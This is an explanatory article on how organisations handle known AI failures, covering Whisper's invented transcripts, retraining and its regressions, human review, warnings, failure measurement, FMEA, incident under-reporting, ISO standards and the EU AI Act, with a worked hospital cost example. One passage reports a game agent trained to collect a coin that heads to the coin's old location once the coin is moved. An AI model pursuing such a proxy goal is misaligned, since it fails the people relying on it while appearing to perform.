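# Handling Known Failures of AI Systems: Fixing the Model, Sending Cases to Human Review, or Warning Users

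## What a known failure is and how it can be handled

AI systems often fail repeatedly in the same way, and the people who build or use a system often know about the fault while it is still in service. They can change the system, send the affected cases to a person, warn users about the weakness, or stop using the system where it fails. The subject draws on software engineering, the safety standards of industries such as car-making, and the law of product safety and liability.

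Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, has a well-documented failure of this kind. It usually transcribes speech accurately, but over silence, music or background noise it often outputs sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucination. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran 42 clips of room noise through whisper-large-v3, one of the largest versions, and it output words for 61.9% of them. Hallucination also occurs in recordings of real speech, which contain silences too. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in 2023 and confirmed invented text in 187 of them. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness.

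Fixing this failure means changing Whisper, or the software around it, so that silence yields no text. A developer might retrain the model on silent clips paired with empty transcripts, or put a voice detector in front of it. Escalation means sending doubtful passages, such as those where Whisper outputs words but the detector finds no voice, to a person who listens to the recording. A warning leaves the output unchanged and tells people about the failure. In the model card for *Whisper*, the description that accompanies the download, OpenAI states that transcripts may include text nobody spoke and recommends against use in high-risk domains. A scope restriction prohibits using the system in conditions where it fails. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes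 uses of the Whisper service it runs itself.

### Known failures, stray errors, unknown weaknesses and attacks

A known failure mode is a recurring problem in a system that its provider or deployer has already identified. The provider is the company that builds the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

Calling something a failure requires a standard. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international software engineering vocabulary in which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it "within specified limits". Someone has to specify those limits. This is easy for transcribing silent audio, because the correct transcript is empty and any word is wrong. It is harder for a chatbot's advice, because people may disagree about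 what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim about reliability also needs a stated operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds) and evidence gathered under those conditions.

A failure mode differs from a stray error because it recurs in similar circumstances, even if the wording of the output changes. In one recording that Koenecke and colleagues studied, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023, Whisper transcribed this as an instruction to take the bread and add butter, then invented a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl. In May, it made the same small mistakes but invented a different sentence, about egg wash. The wrong verb is an ordinary mishearing and gives little help in predicting the next one. The invented sentences belong to a failure mode.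 Such inventions were more frequent for people whose recordings contained longer stretches without any voice, a common symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To detect inventions, the researchers ran each recording twice and looked for passages that differed.

Safety engineers make a similar distinction between random and systematic failures. A hardware component disabled by radiation has failed at random, and engineers can describe such events with a failure rate. Khlaaf notes that software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and persist until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) classifies Whisper's hallucinations as systematic. An organisation can fix a stray error by correcting that one output, but for a failure mode it has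 to decide what to do about every case that meets the same condition.

An unknown weakness may be as regular as a known one, but nobody has identified it yet. ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, formalizes this distinction. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them, and it aims to shrink the set that is both hazardous and unknown. A weakness can stay in that set for a long time if the test material rarely triggers it. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for clips on which Whisper either looped or output words where a detector found no speech. In AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, Whisper did one or the other on 54.70% of clips. In GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but whose editors cut the clips to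 fit the speech, the figure was 0.41%. A team that tested only on GigaSpeech could have reported in good faith that the problem was negligible. Developers can't write a specific warning or an escalation rule for an unknown weakness, so they have to rely on broader testing and on monitoring the system in use.

Deliberate attacks are a different problem because an attacker looks for weak points and adapts to whatever the defender does, unlike an accidental trigger such as silence in a recording. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) gives the example of spectacle frames whose printed pattern defeats facial recognition. Explaining failures openly can also help attackers. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for product designers, points out that an email program that explained why it had let each spam message through would teach spammers to evade the filter.

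The line between known failures and misuse is less clear, because people also use systems wrongly without meaning any harm. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a developer can foresee, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Medical centres that transcribe consultations with Whisper-based tools, despite OpenAI's advice about high-risk domains, seem to be an example of such misuse. They are not attacking the system, and any harm that follows comes from the known failure.

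### Why a learned system is hard to repair

People write the instructions in an ordinary program, and they can usually trace a failure to a particular place in the code. If a payroll program counts public holidays twice, a programmer can find the line that does it, correct it and add a test that will catch the mistake if it returns.

No single line of code in Whisper determines what it outputs during silence. Whisper-large-v3 consists of about 1,550 million parameters, which are numbers set during training. A training program feeds the model audio, compares its output with the desired transcript, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that transcript more likely. OpenAI repeated this over five million hours of audio. The model uses the same parameters for many different recordings, and a great many of these parameters together cause it to output "thank you for watching" over background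 music. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) makes the general point that the cause of such a fault is spread across the whole model, so a conventional debugger cannot isolate it.

The failure is also hard to separate from the model's skill at transcription. OpenAI suspects that Whisper combines two tasks, transcribing the audio and predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language. When the audio gives little evidence of what was said, Whisper relies mainly on prediction. Presumably the same prediction helps it work out mumbled words from context, so a developer cannot simply remove it.

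Retraining a model to fix one failure can make others worse. Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, retrained a smaller version of Whisper on a mixture that included audio without speech. In Zolkepli's tests, the retrained model output words on 16.7% of the silent clips, down from 59.5% before retraining. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases that were in the audio, down from 68.0%, and returned nothing for 58.0% of clips containing repeated speech. It had acquired a general bias against outputting text. Engineers use the term "regression" for a new or worse failure caused by a change. Zolkepli's own best attempt added spoken examples of the phrases Whisper tends to invent and adjusted about 115 million parameters. It cut the rate on silent clips to 2.4% and improved the recovery of real phrases, but the model still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%.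 Its average accuracy across 58 languages also got worse.

Part of a failure's cause can sometimes be located inside the model. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) found that a fairly small set of features inside Whisper carries much of the information about whether it is about to invent text. Adjusting those features while the model ran reduced the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. This repair was partly targeted, but it left more than a quarter of the failures in place, which correcting a line of code normally would not.

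A deployed system also contains ordinary software, which people can change by adding a voice detector, blocking a list of phrases or adjusting a threshold. Pan and colleagues count tighter gates of this sort as repairs, alongside retraining. Because these repairs sit outside the model, they can be lost when an organisation changes the software that runs it. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a common program for running models, lacks the silence and confidence thresholds that come with Whisper's own software.

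Whichever route a developer takes, the result is harder to check than with ordinary code. According to the essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, after retraining, the developer can be sure only that the bad behaviour is absent for the inputs somebody tested. The risk that remains once all the chosen measures are in place is called the residual risk.

### Out-of-distribution cases

Many known failures occur on inputs unlike the ones developers used to train and test the system. These inputs are usually called out-of-distribution cases, where "distribution" means the range of examples in the training and test data and how often each kind appears. One example in Google PAIR's guide is someone pointing a plant identification app at a dog.

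A system can give a wrong answer to such an input with high confidence. Suppose the app knows three plants and computes raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 for a photograph. A common last step, the softmax function, converts each raw score *z* into *e^z* divided by the sum of *e^z* over all three plants, so that the results add up to one. The first plant gets 97.6%. If the dog matches every plant badly, with raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, the first plant still gets 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The percentage compares this plant with the other two and doesn't indicate whether the photograph shows a plant.

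AI systems that take actions can fail in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent went past the coin to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that spot had always earned the same reward, so nothing in the training data separated the two.

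Many speech systems output text when a recording contains no speech. Zolkepli argues that models trained on Whisper's transcripts get almost no examples whose correct output is empty, because people who assemble speech datasets trim recordings to the speech and remove transcripts that look like nonsense. It is less clear how far this argument applies to Whisper itself, since OpenAI has not published its training recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports tests in which four other speech systems also output text for between 25% and 36% of noise-only files.

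An out-of-distribution case can belong to a known failure mode, as silence does, and anyone can write a rule for silence. Other out-of-distribution cases are unexpected, and a rule that relies on the system's own confidence will miss a case like the dog. Pan and colleagues would therefore count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and either abstains or refers the case to a person.

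### Who can see the failure, and who can change it

Besides the provider and the deployer, there is the reviewer, who decides or checks cases that the system passes on, and the user, who relies on the result. Nabla's medical transcription tool involved all four. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that Nabla had built the tool on Whisper and that 40 health systems and over 30,000 clinicians had started using it. OpenAI was the model's provider, and Nabla, which had adapted the model to medical language, was the product's provider. The health systems were deployers. Clinicians were reviewers because they had to edit and approve each note, and anyone who later relied on the note was a user.

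The provider can see the parameters, the training data and its own test results, and it can retrain the model, but it often knows little about the cases its customers handle. If it makes the model downloadable, it also gives up control over how the model is used. OpenAI concedes that it cannot restrict Whisper to intended uses after release. Anyone with the skill can also retrain a downloadable model, as Mesolitica did, and so take over part of the provider's role.

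A deployer knows its own cases, as a stroke clinic knows that its patients often pause for a long time when they speak. The deployer can choose where to use the tool, which settings to apply, which outputs a person must check and how long to keep the recordings. But it generally cannot inspect how the provider trained the model, so it relies on the provider's documentation. This is why MITRE urges developers to record a system's assumptions and limits for its users.

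Reviewers can correct only the case in front of them, and only if they have something to check it against. Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so a clinician who doubted a sentence could check it only against their memory of the conversation. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann.

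Users typically see only the output. They can decline to rely on it, look for confirmation elsewhere or report a mistake they notice, but some users cannot notice the mistakes. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology access programme at Gallaudet University, told the same reporters that deaf and hard-of-hearing people have no way to tell invented captions from the text around them.

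Each response therefore gives the work to somebody different. The provider has to find, make and test a fix. When a case is escalated, the reviewer has to find the error despite the well-known tendency to accept a machine's output, and the reviewer's employer has to pay for the time. A user who is given a warning has to remember it, recognise when it applies and have some way of checking. Under a restriction, the deployer has to get the work done by other means, or people go without the service. The EU's AI Act ranks such measures for high-risk systems, but an organisation can combine them. In the Nabla case, OpenAI had published its warning, the clinicians had to approve the notes, and Nabla said that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem.

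## Measuring the failure and the harm it does

The first signs of a failure are usually scattered complaints, few of which point to a cause. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began reporting worse answers. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers eventually found three overlapping bugs, one of which sent some short requests to servers configured for very long inputs.

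Once the engineers knew this condition, they could count the requests that met it. The bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one version, Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while using Anthropic's programming tool. These figures measure exposure to the bug. Anthropic did not publish how often a misrouted request got a worse answer, so outsiders cannot estimate the number of bad answers.

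### From complaints to a description

To choose a response, an organisation needs to know what condition triggers the failure, how often the system fails under that condition and how many cases meet it. It also needs to know how severe the consequences are, whether they are reversible, and whether anyone can recognise the condition before the system acts.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to sort 100,000 referral letters a year into urgent and routine. Several patients with urgent problems complain that they waited weeks for an appointment, and staff find that many of their letters were handwritten. The tool is probably more prone to error on handwritten letters, but the hospital can't tell how often it gets them wrong, because the complaints lead only to letters that went wrong. To measure the error rate, clinicians have to compare their own decisions with the tool's on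 a sample of handwritten letters, including ones that nobody complained about, and then do the same for typed letters.

| | Handwritten letters | Typed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a year | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Share in which the tool marks an urgent case routine | 4% | 0.2% |
| Urgent cases missed a year | 200 | 190 |
| Sign visible before sorting | Handwriting | None known |

Both rates are shares of all letters of that kind, whether urgent or not. If one in five handwritten letters were urgent, a miss in 4% of all handwritten letters would mean the tool missed 20% of the urgent ones.

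A missed case does not always harm the patient, because some patients can safely wait and others call to ask what happened. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant effect on treatment failure within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the system. The rate of harmful advice would have been a poor guide to the harm patients suffered.

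Whether the harm can be reversed depends largely on how soon somebody notices the error. If a clerk finds a misfiled letter after two days, the patient has lost two days, but if a tumour grows during a three-month wait, the eventual appointment may not undo the damage.

### Recognising the condition in time

The hospital can send a letter to human review only if something sets it apart before the tool's decision takes effect. A clerk can see handwriting, and software can probably detect it in a scan, so the hospital can send all 5,000 handwritten letters to a person without knowing which 200 the tool would get wrong. The 190 typed misses have no known sign in common. Unless the hospital finds one, somebody would have to read all 95,000 typed letters to catch them, and the tool would no longer save any reading.

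The sign might be a poor scan, a missing page or a low confidence score. It usually can't be the error itself, because a tool that could detect that it had misjudged a letter could often have judged it correctly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding in advance how a system will handle uncertainty and inputs outside the conditions in which its developers validated it.

It also matters who can recognise the condition that triggers a failure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from spring 2026 that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. After that, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Software can measure idle time exactly and users can notice it, so Anthropic could have written a useful warning once it knew the condition, but finding it took over a week. Two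 other changes had affected different parts of the traffic on different dates, and the combined effect looked like a general decline. In the misrouting case of 2025, users could not see which server had answered them, so they could not have acted on a warning about the wrong servers.

### What an average conceals

The hospital's tool misses 390 urgent cases in every 100,000 letters, or 0.39%. Handwritten letters make up 5% of the post but account for just over half of the misses. If the tool's miss rate on handwritten letters doubled to 8%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.59%. A manager who checked a few hundred mixed letters each month would probably not notice the change.

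Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found much larger gaps in a model with respectable average accuracy. Their model, which checks chest X-rays for an enlarged heart, was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. The published rates suggest that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 85%. The trained model found 47% of the enlarged hearts.

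The researchers first compared groups defined by recorded characteristics such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. The model's accuracy across these groups ranged from 80% to 94%. They then had an algorithm sort the images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and visual features from a second model. Accuracy across these groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In the worst group, the model reported an enlarged heart on almost every image and correctly identified only 2% of the images without one.

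Some of these groups had no obvious meaning. Two that looked alike in the hospital's records differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model found. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly points out that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have available. Even if nobody could describe a group in a warning, software could in principle identify a new X-ray as belonging to it and send the X-ray to a radiologist.

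Choosing the right categories matters even when the records are good. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. When the person was in the database, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was not, it should have returned nobody above the match threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, it wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people combines 0.4% for men with 9.9% for women, so a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have understated the problem for Black women and greatly overstated it for Black men.

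The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts police use at about 25,000 searches a month. To estimate the number of false matches from these rates, we would also need to know the threshold in use and how many searches in each group are for people who aren't in the database.

### How much a test can establish

Suppose the hospital's 4% came from a test on 1,000 handwritten letters, in which the tool missed 40 urgent cases. Another thousand letters would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One common method, Wilson's, gives the limits as

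(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate (0.04), *n* is the number of letters (1,000) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This works out at 0.0418 ± 0.0123, or about 3.0% to 5.4%. On 5,000 letters a year, that is roughly 150 to 270 misses.

The hospital has to seek out handwritten letters to get an interval this narrow. A random sample of a thousand letters from all the post would include about 50 handwritten ones. If the tool missed two of those, the observed rate would again be 4%, but the interval would run from about 1% to 13.5%.

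The calculation accounts only for chance in which letters were sampled. It assumes that the test letters resemble future ones and that each is independent of the others. If a dozen doctors wrote all 1,000, the hospital has mostly tested the tool on a dozen people's handwriting. The clinicians who set the correct answers may also disagree about what counts as urgent.

A test with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% interval that starts at zero. A thousand typed letters without a miss would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 285 misses a year among 95,000 letters. In the example, the true rate on typed letters is 0.2%, and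 about one in seven tests of a thousand letters would find no misses. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the hospital would need about 1,500 letters without a miss. The same arithmetic applies when it tests a repair.

### Scoring failures against one another

Organisations often have many failures to deal with and lack good figures for most of them. Engineers in other industries have long used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, to compare such problems. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a procedure in which a team lists what the system has to do, how each function could fail, what would cause the failure, and what its effects would be, both locally and in the wider system. For the hospital, the cause might be illegible handwriting, the local effect a letter in the wrong queue, and the wider effect a patient treated too late.

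The team then scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure or its cause is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and proposes actions to reduce the risks. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes a common practice of simply working on the problem with the largest number.

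An article in Quality Digest argues that multiplying the scores is invalid because they are ranks. A failure with an occurrence score of 8 happens more often than one scored 4, but not necessarily twice as often. If 4 stood for one failure in 10,000 cases and 8 for one in 50, the second failure would be 200 times as common, yet its priority number would only double. Very different problems can also get the same priority number. A rare but lethal failure scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, and so does a frequent nuisance scored 2, 5 and 4.

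The detection score is also hard to set for the referral tool. Staff can easily spot handwriting but not a misfiled letter, so a team could reasonably enter 2 or 9. With a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 6, the priority number would be either 96 or 432. The hospital would do better to record separately whether staff can recognise the condition beforehand and whether they would notice the error afterwards.

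Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* reports that the American and German car industry associations, in their joint 2019 handbook, replaced the product of the three scores with a table that assigns combinations of them to one of three priorities. The scores are still matters of judgement, but whoever writes the table can give a lethal failure high priority however rare it is.

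The list of failures is useful even without the scores. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by linking each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. Some of the causes they list are organisational, such as incomplete classification of incidents, and these affect whether anyone notices a technical failure.

### Why incident reports under-count failures

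A hospital that relied on complaints would probably miss many of its tool's errors. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors from the US health department checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured cases of harm the inspectors had already identified. Half were missing, often because the hospitals defined harm narrowly. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that only 14% were captured. Both reviews covered hospital harm in general, but at those rates the hospital in the example would hear of 100 or 28 of its tool's 200 misses on handwritten letters. It might hear of fewer, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a letter joins the routine queue.

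People who notice a problem may not report it formally. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a Swiss survey about electronic medical records, physicians preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors rather than use the hospital's IT department or its incident reporting system.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2010 to 2023. They matched 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices, and more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The small number of reports about the other devices is weak evidence that they work well, because the database does not record how often people use each device and a diligent manufacturer may report more. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was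 a health professional.

Some failures can't appear in a single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients, but together the predictions greatly overstate how common the disease is. Similarly, one misfiled handwritten letter looks like a stray error until somebody counts how many others were misfiled.

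Public databases of AI incidents also have gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that these databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that sudden, alarming events get reported, while slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report.

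Formal studies do not reliably fill these gaps. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of such systems in use. Only two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the AI's recommendations.

Better reports would help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each report to include the software version, the state of the input, the severity, the patient group affected, any recurrence and, where possible, the number of cases exposed. But the hospital can measure its miss rate only by checking letters that nobody has complained about. If clinicians re-read 250 handwritten and 250 typed letters chosen at random, they would find about ten misses in the handwritten letters and probably none in the typed ones.

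## Choosing between fixing, human review and warning

A machine with two moving parts close together can crush a worker's hand. Its designer can narrow the gap until a hand no longer fits, put a guard over it, or paint a warning beside it. ISO (2025) prescribes that order in a draft of the new edition of ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety. Designers must first try to eliminate a hazard, or reduce the risk from it, through the design itself. Where that isn't feasible or isn't enough, they add guards and other protective devices. Finally, they tell users about the risks that remain.

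BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes the same three steps in the risk management standard for medical devices. For example, a manufacturer worried about people reusing a single-use device should try to make reuse impossible through design before relying on a printed warning.

The hospital that sorts referral letters with an AI tool could retrain the tool to judge handwritten letters better, which would be a design measure. It could send those letters to a clinician as a safeguard, and it could provide information by telling the doctors who write them about the weakness. The hospital may need all three, because each later step deals with the risk that the earlier ones leave.

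### Why design comes first

ISO's reason for the order is that safety features in the design of the machine itself will probably keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in nearly the same words more than twenty years earlier. A retrained referral tool would treat the same letter the same way throughout the day, but a clinician might treat it differently at the end of a long shift, and a doctor who received a warning in March may have forgotten it by June.

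ISO tells designers to consider whether people will have a reason to bypass a safeguard, for instance because it slows production. A hospital that bought the tool to save reading time has such a reason to cut back on review when letters pile up. Designers must also allow for the fact that training and workplace procedures are less reliable than proven technical measures.

Retraining an AI model may not count as a proven measure. An engineer can measure the gap in a machine, and its width won't change, but a retrained model is harder to check and may have a regression, as Mesolitica's version of Whisper did. Under ISO's method, designers have to check after each measure whether it has created a new hazard or increased another risk, and BSI describes a similar check for medical devices. The danger of a regression is therefore a reason to test a fix and perhaps to keep a safeguard, although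 a bad enough regression can make the fix worse than the fault.

The other main objection is cost, since a provider might spend a lot to remove a rare failure that a person could catch for a few dollars a case. ISO ranks cost last of four considerations, after safety, the machine's ability to perform its function and its ease of use. But ISO also includes cost in a note to its definition of tolerable risk. The term usually means the level at which further measures that are technically and financially feasible would no longer reduce the risk significantly.

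### The same order in the EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act repeats the three steps for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. Paragraph 5, as published in the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the amended text, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks that they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers, such as hospitals, information and, where appropriate, training. Paragraph 5 does not require anyone to inform patients.

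Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably address through design, development or adequate technical information. If the hospital has too few clinicians to read the letters set aside for review, the provider can hardly solve that by changing the tool.

#### "As far as technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". The final wording is milder, but lawyers disagree about how much milder. The European Parliament wanted an explicit test of reasonableness in paragraph 5 but did not get it. The legislators did add such a test elsewhere in the article, so providers have to look only for known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

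Read literally, the phrase excuses a provider from fixes that nobody knows how to build, but not from fixes that are merely expensive. Some lawyers think this is too strict, because the Act also aims to support innovation and a word like "acceptable" leaves room for weighing costs. On their reading, a provider could stop once the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevented. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes a middle position based on the safety-regulation principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Providers would have to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a fix that costs somewhat more than it saves would still be compulsory.

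#### "Acceptable" residual risk

After all these measures, the remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The risk from one hazard can be acceptable when the overall risk is not. For example, retraining might reduce the risk from handwritten letters to a tolerable level but raise the risk from typed ones, and a provider that checked only handwriting would miss the increase.

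The Act contains no figure for what is acceptable. As Teichmann notes, it relies on broad principles for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. ISO defines tolerable risk by what people accept in a given context under society's current values, with the law as a minimum. In practice, the provider first judges what is acceptable, and a regulator may later disagree. But the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. If a test showed that the tool missed urgent cases in 4% of handwritten letters, the provider could not then set the limit at 4%.

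According to BSI, ISO 14971 lets manufacturers weigh a device's benefits against a risk that is still too high but cannot practicably be reduced further. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, they must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. Article 9 contains no such weighing of benefits, and lawyers dispute whether a provider may count its system's usefulness in its favour. The answer would matter to the hospital if the tool got thousands of patients an appointment sooner but misfiled a few hundred.

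ISO also distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's measures as well. A provider might accept a weakness because it assumes hospitals will check handwritten letters carefully. If they don't, patients face a larger risk than the provider accepted.

#### Where human oversight fits

Paragraph 5 does not mention human review. It fits best with the controls in the second step, but this depends on how the provider arranges it. If the tool will not sort a handwritten letter until a clinician has read it, the provider has built in a control. If the provider only recommends in the manual that hospitals check such letters, it has supplied information, and the protection depends on the hospital following the advice. Even the built-in control is more like an alarm than a metal cover, because it protects people only if the clinician responds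 correctly.

Article 14 of the Act separately requires providers to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it. This oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements. A provider that fixes a failure would therefore still have this duty.

#### When the duties apply

None of this binds providers yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. The later date would cover the referral tool if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a commentary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the EU dropped a plan to link the dates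 to the completion of technical standards, so the duties may take effect before there is detailed guidance on how to meet them. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will limit Article 9 for products because other EU laws protect people equally well.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage repairs, because retraining an old tool might count as a significant change and make it subject to all the duties, while adding a paragraph to the manual presumably would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

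### What each response costs the hospital

The referral tool misses 390 urgent cases a year, 200 in handwritten letters and 190 in typed ones. If each miss causes an average of $5,000 of harm, counting extra treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the total is $1.95 million a year.

Retraining has a one-time cost of $300,000. It cuts the miss rate on handwritten letters from 4% to 1%, which leaves 50 misses a year, but raises the rate on typed letters from 0.2% to 0.24%. Because there are 95,000 typed letters, this small increase adds 38 misses, for a total of 228, and cancels a quarter of the improvement on handwriting. Retraining still prevents a net 112 misses a year and repays its cost in about six and a half months.

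Review costs $25 a letter. Clerks recognise 90% of the handwritten letters and pass them to clinicians, who read 4,500 a year for $112,500. If the 200 misses in handwritten letters are spread evenly, 180 reach a clinician, and clinicians correct 80% of those, or 144. That leaves 246 misses: 36 that clinicians overlook, 20 that never reach them and 190 in typed letters. A hospital could save money by sending only the more doubtful letters to a clinician, but more errors would get through.

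The warning asks doctors to type urgent referrals, or to call if they have written one by hand. It costs almost nothing and prevents 10% of the misses in handwritten letters, or 20 a year.

| Response | Misses left a year | Harm and costs, first year | Harm and costs, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 390 | $1,950,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Warning | 370 | $1,850,000 | $1,850,000 |
| Retraining | 278 | $1,690,000 | $1,390,000 |
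| Review | 246 | $1,342,500 | $1,342,500 |
| Retraining and review | 242 | $1,622,500 | $1,322,500 |

Review is the best single response here, even though the standards put design first. The hospital shouldn't choose a measure just because it has the lowest cost per miss prevented. Over five years, retraining costs about $536 for each miss it prevents and review costs $781. But review prevents more misses, and preventing each one is worth far more than $781.

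Adding retraining to review achieves little. Clinicians would already catch most of the handwriting errors, so retraining would remove only 42 more misses, while adding 38 in typed letters, which nobody reviews. The net reduction of four misses is worth $20,000 a year, so retraining would take 15 years to repay its cost. If it didn't add misses in typed letters, 204 misses would remain and it would repay its cost in about 17 months.

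The hospital might avoid the regression by keeping the old model for typed letters and using the new one only for letters that clerks recognise as handwritten. Combined with review, this would leave 219 misses. Retraining would then take a little over two years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of running two models.

The case for human review is stronger when a failure is rare. If only 500 of the 100,000 letters were handwritten, retraining would prevent 15 misses in those letters but cause about 40 in the typed ones. Even if it caused no new misses, retraining would take four years to pay for itself. Reviewing 90% of the handwritten letters would cost $11,250 a year and prevent about 14 misses, worth $72,000.

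#### If clinicians catch fewer errors

The result depends heavily on how many errors the clinicians catch. If they catch only 40% of the errors that reach them, review prevents 72 misses instead of 144 and leaves 318. It costs the same, because they still read 4,500 letters. Retraining then overtakes review shortly before the end of the first year and is $312,500 a year better from the second year onwards.

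By this calculation, adding review to retraining would then waste money. The retrained tool would send 45 errors to the clinicians, who would catch 18, so the hospital would spend $112,500 to prevent $90,000 of harm. If the clinicians caught 80% of the errors, or 36, the reviews would be worth paying for.

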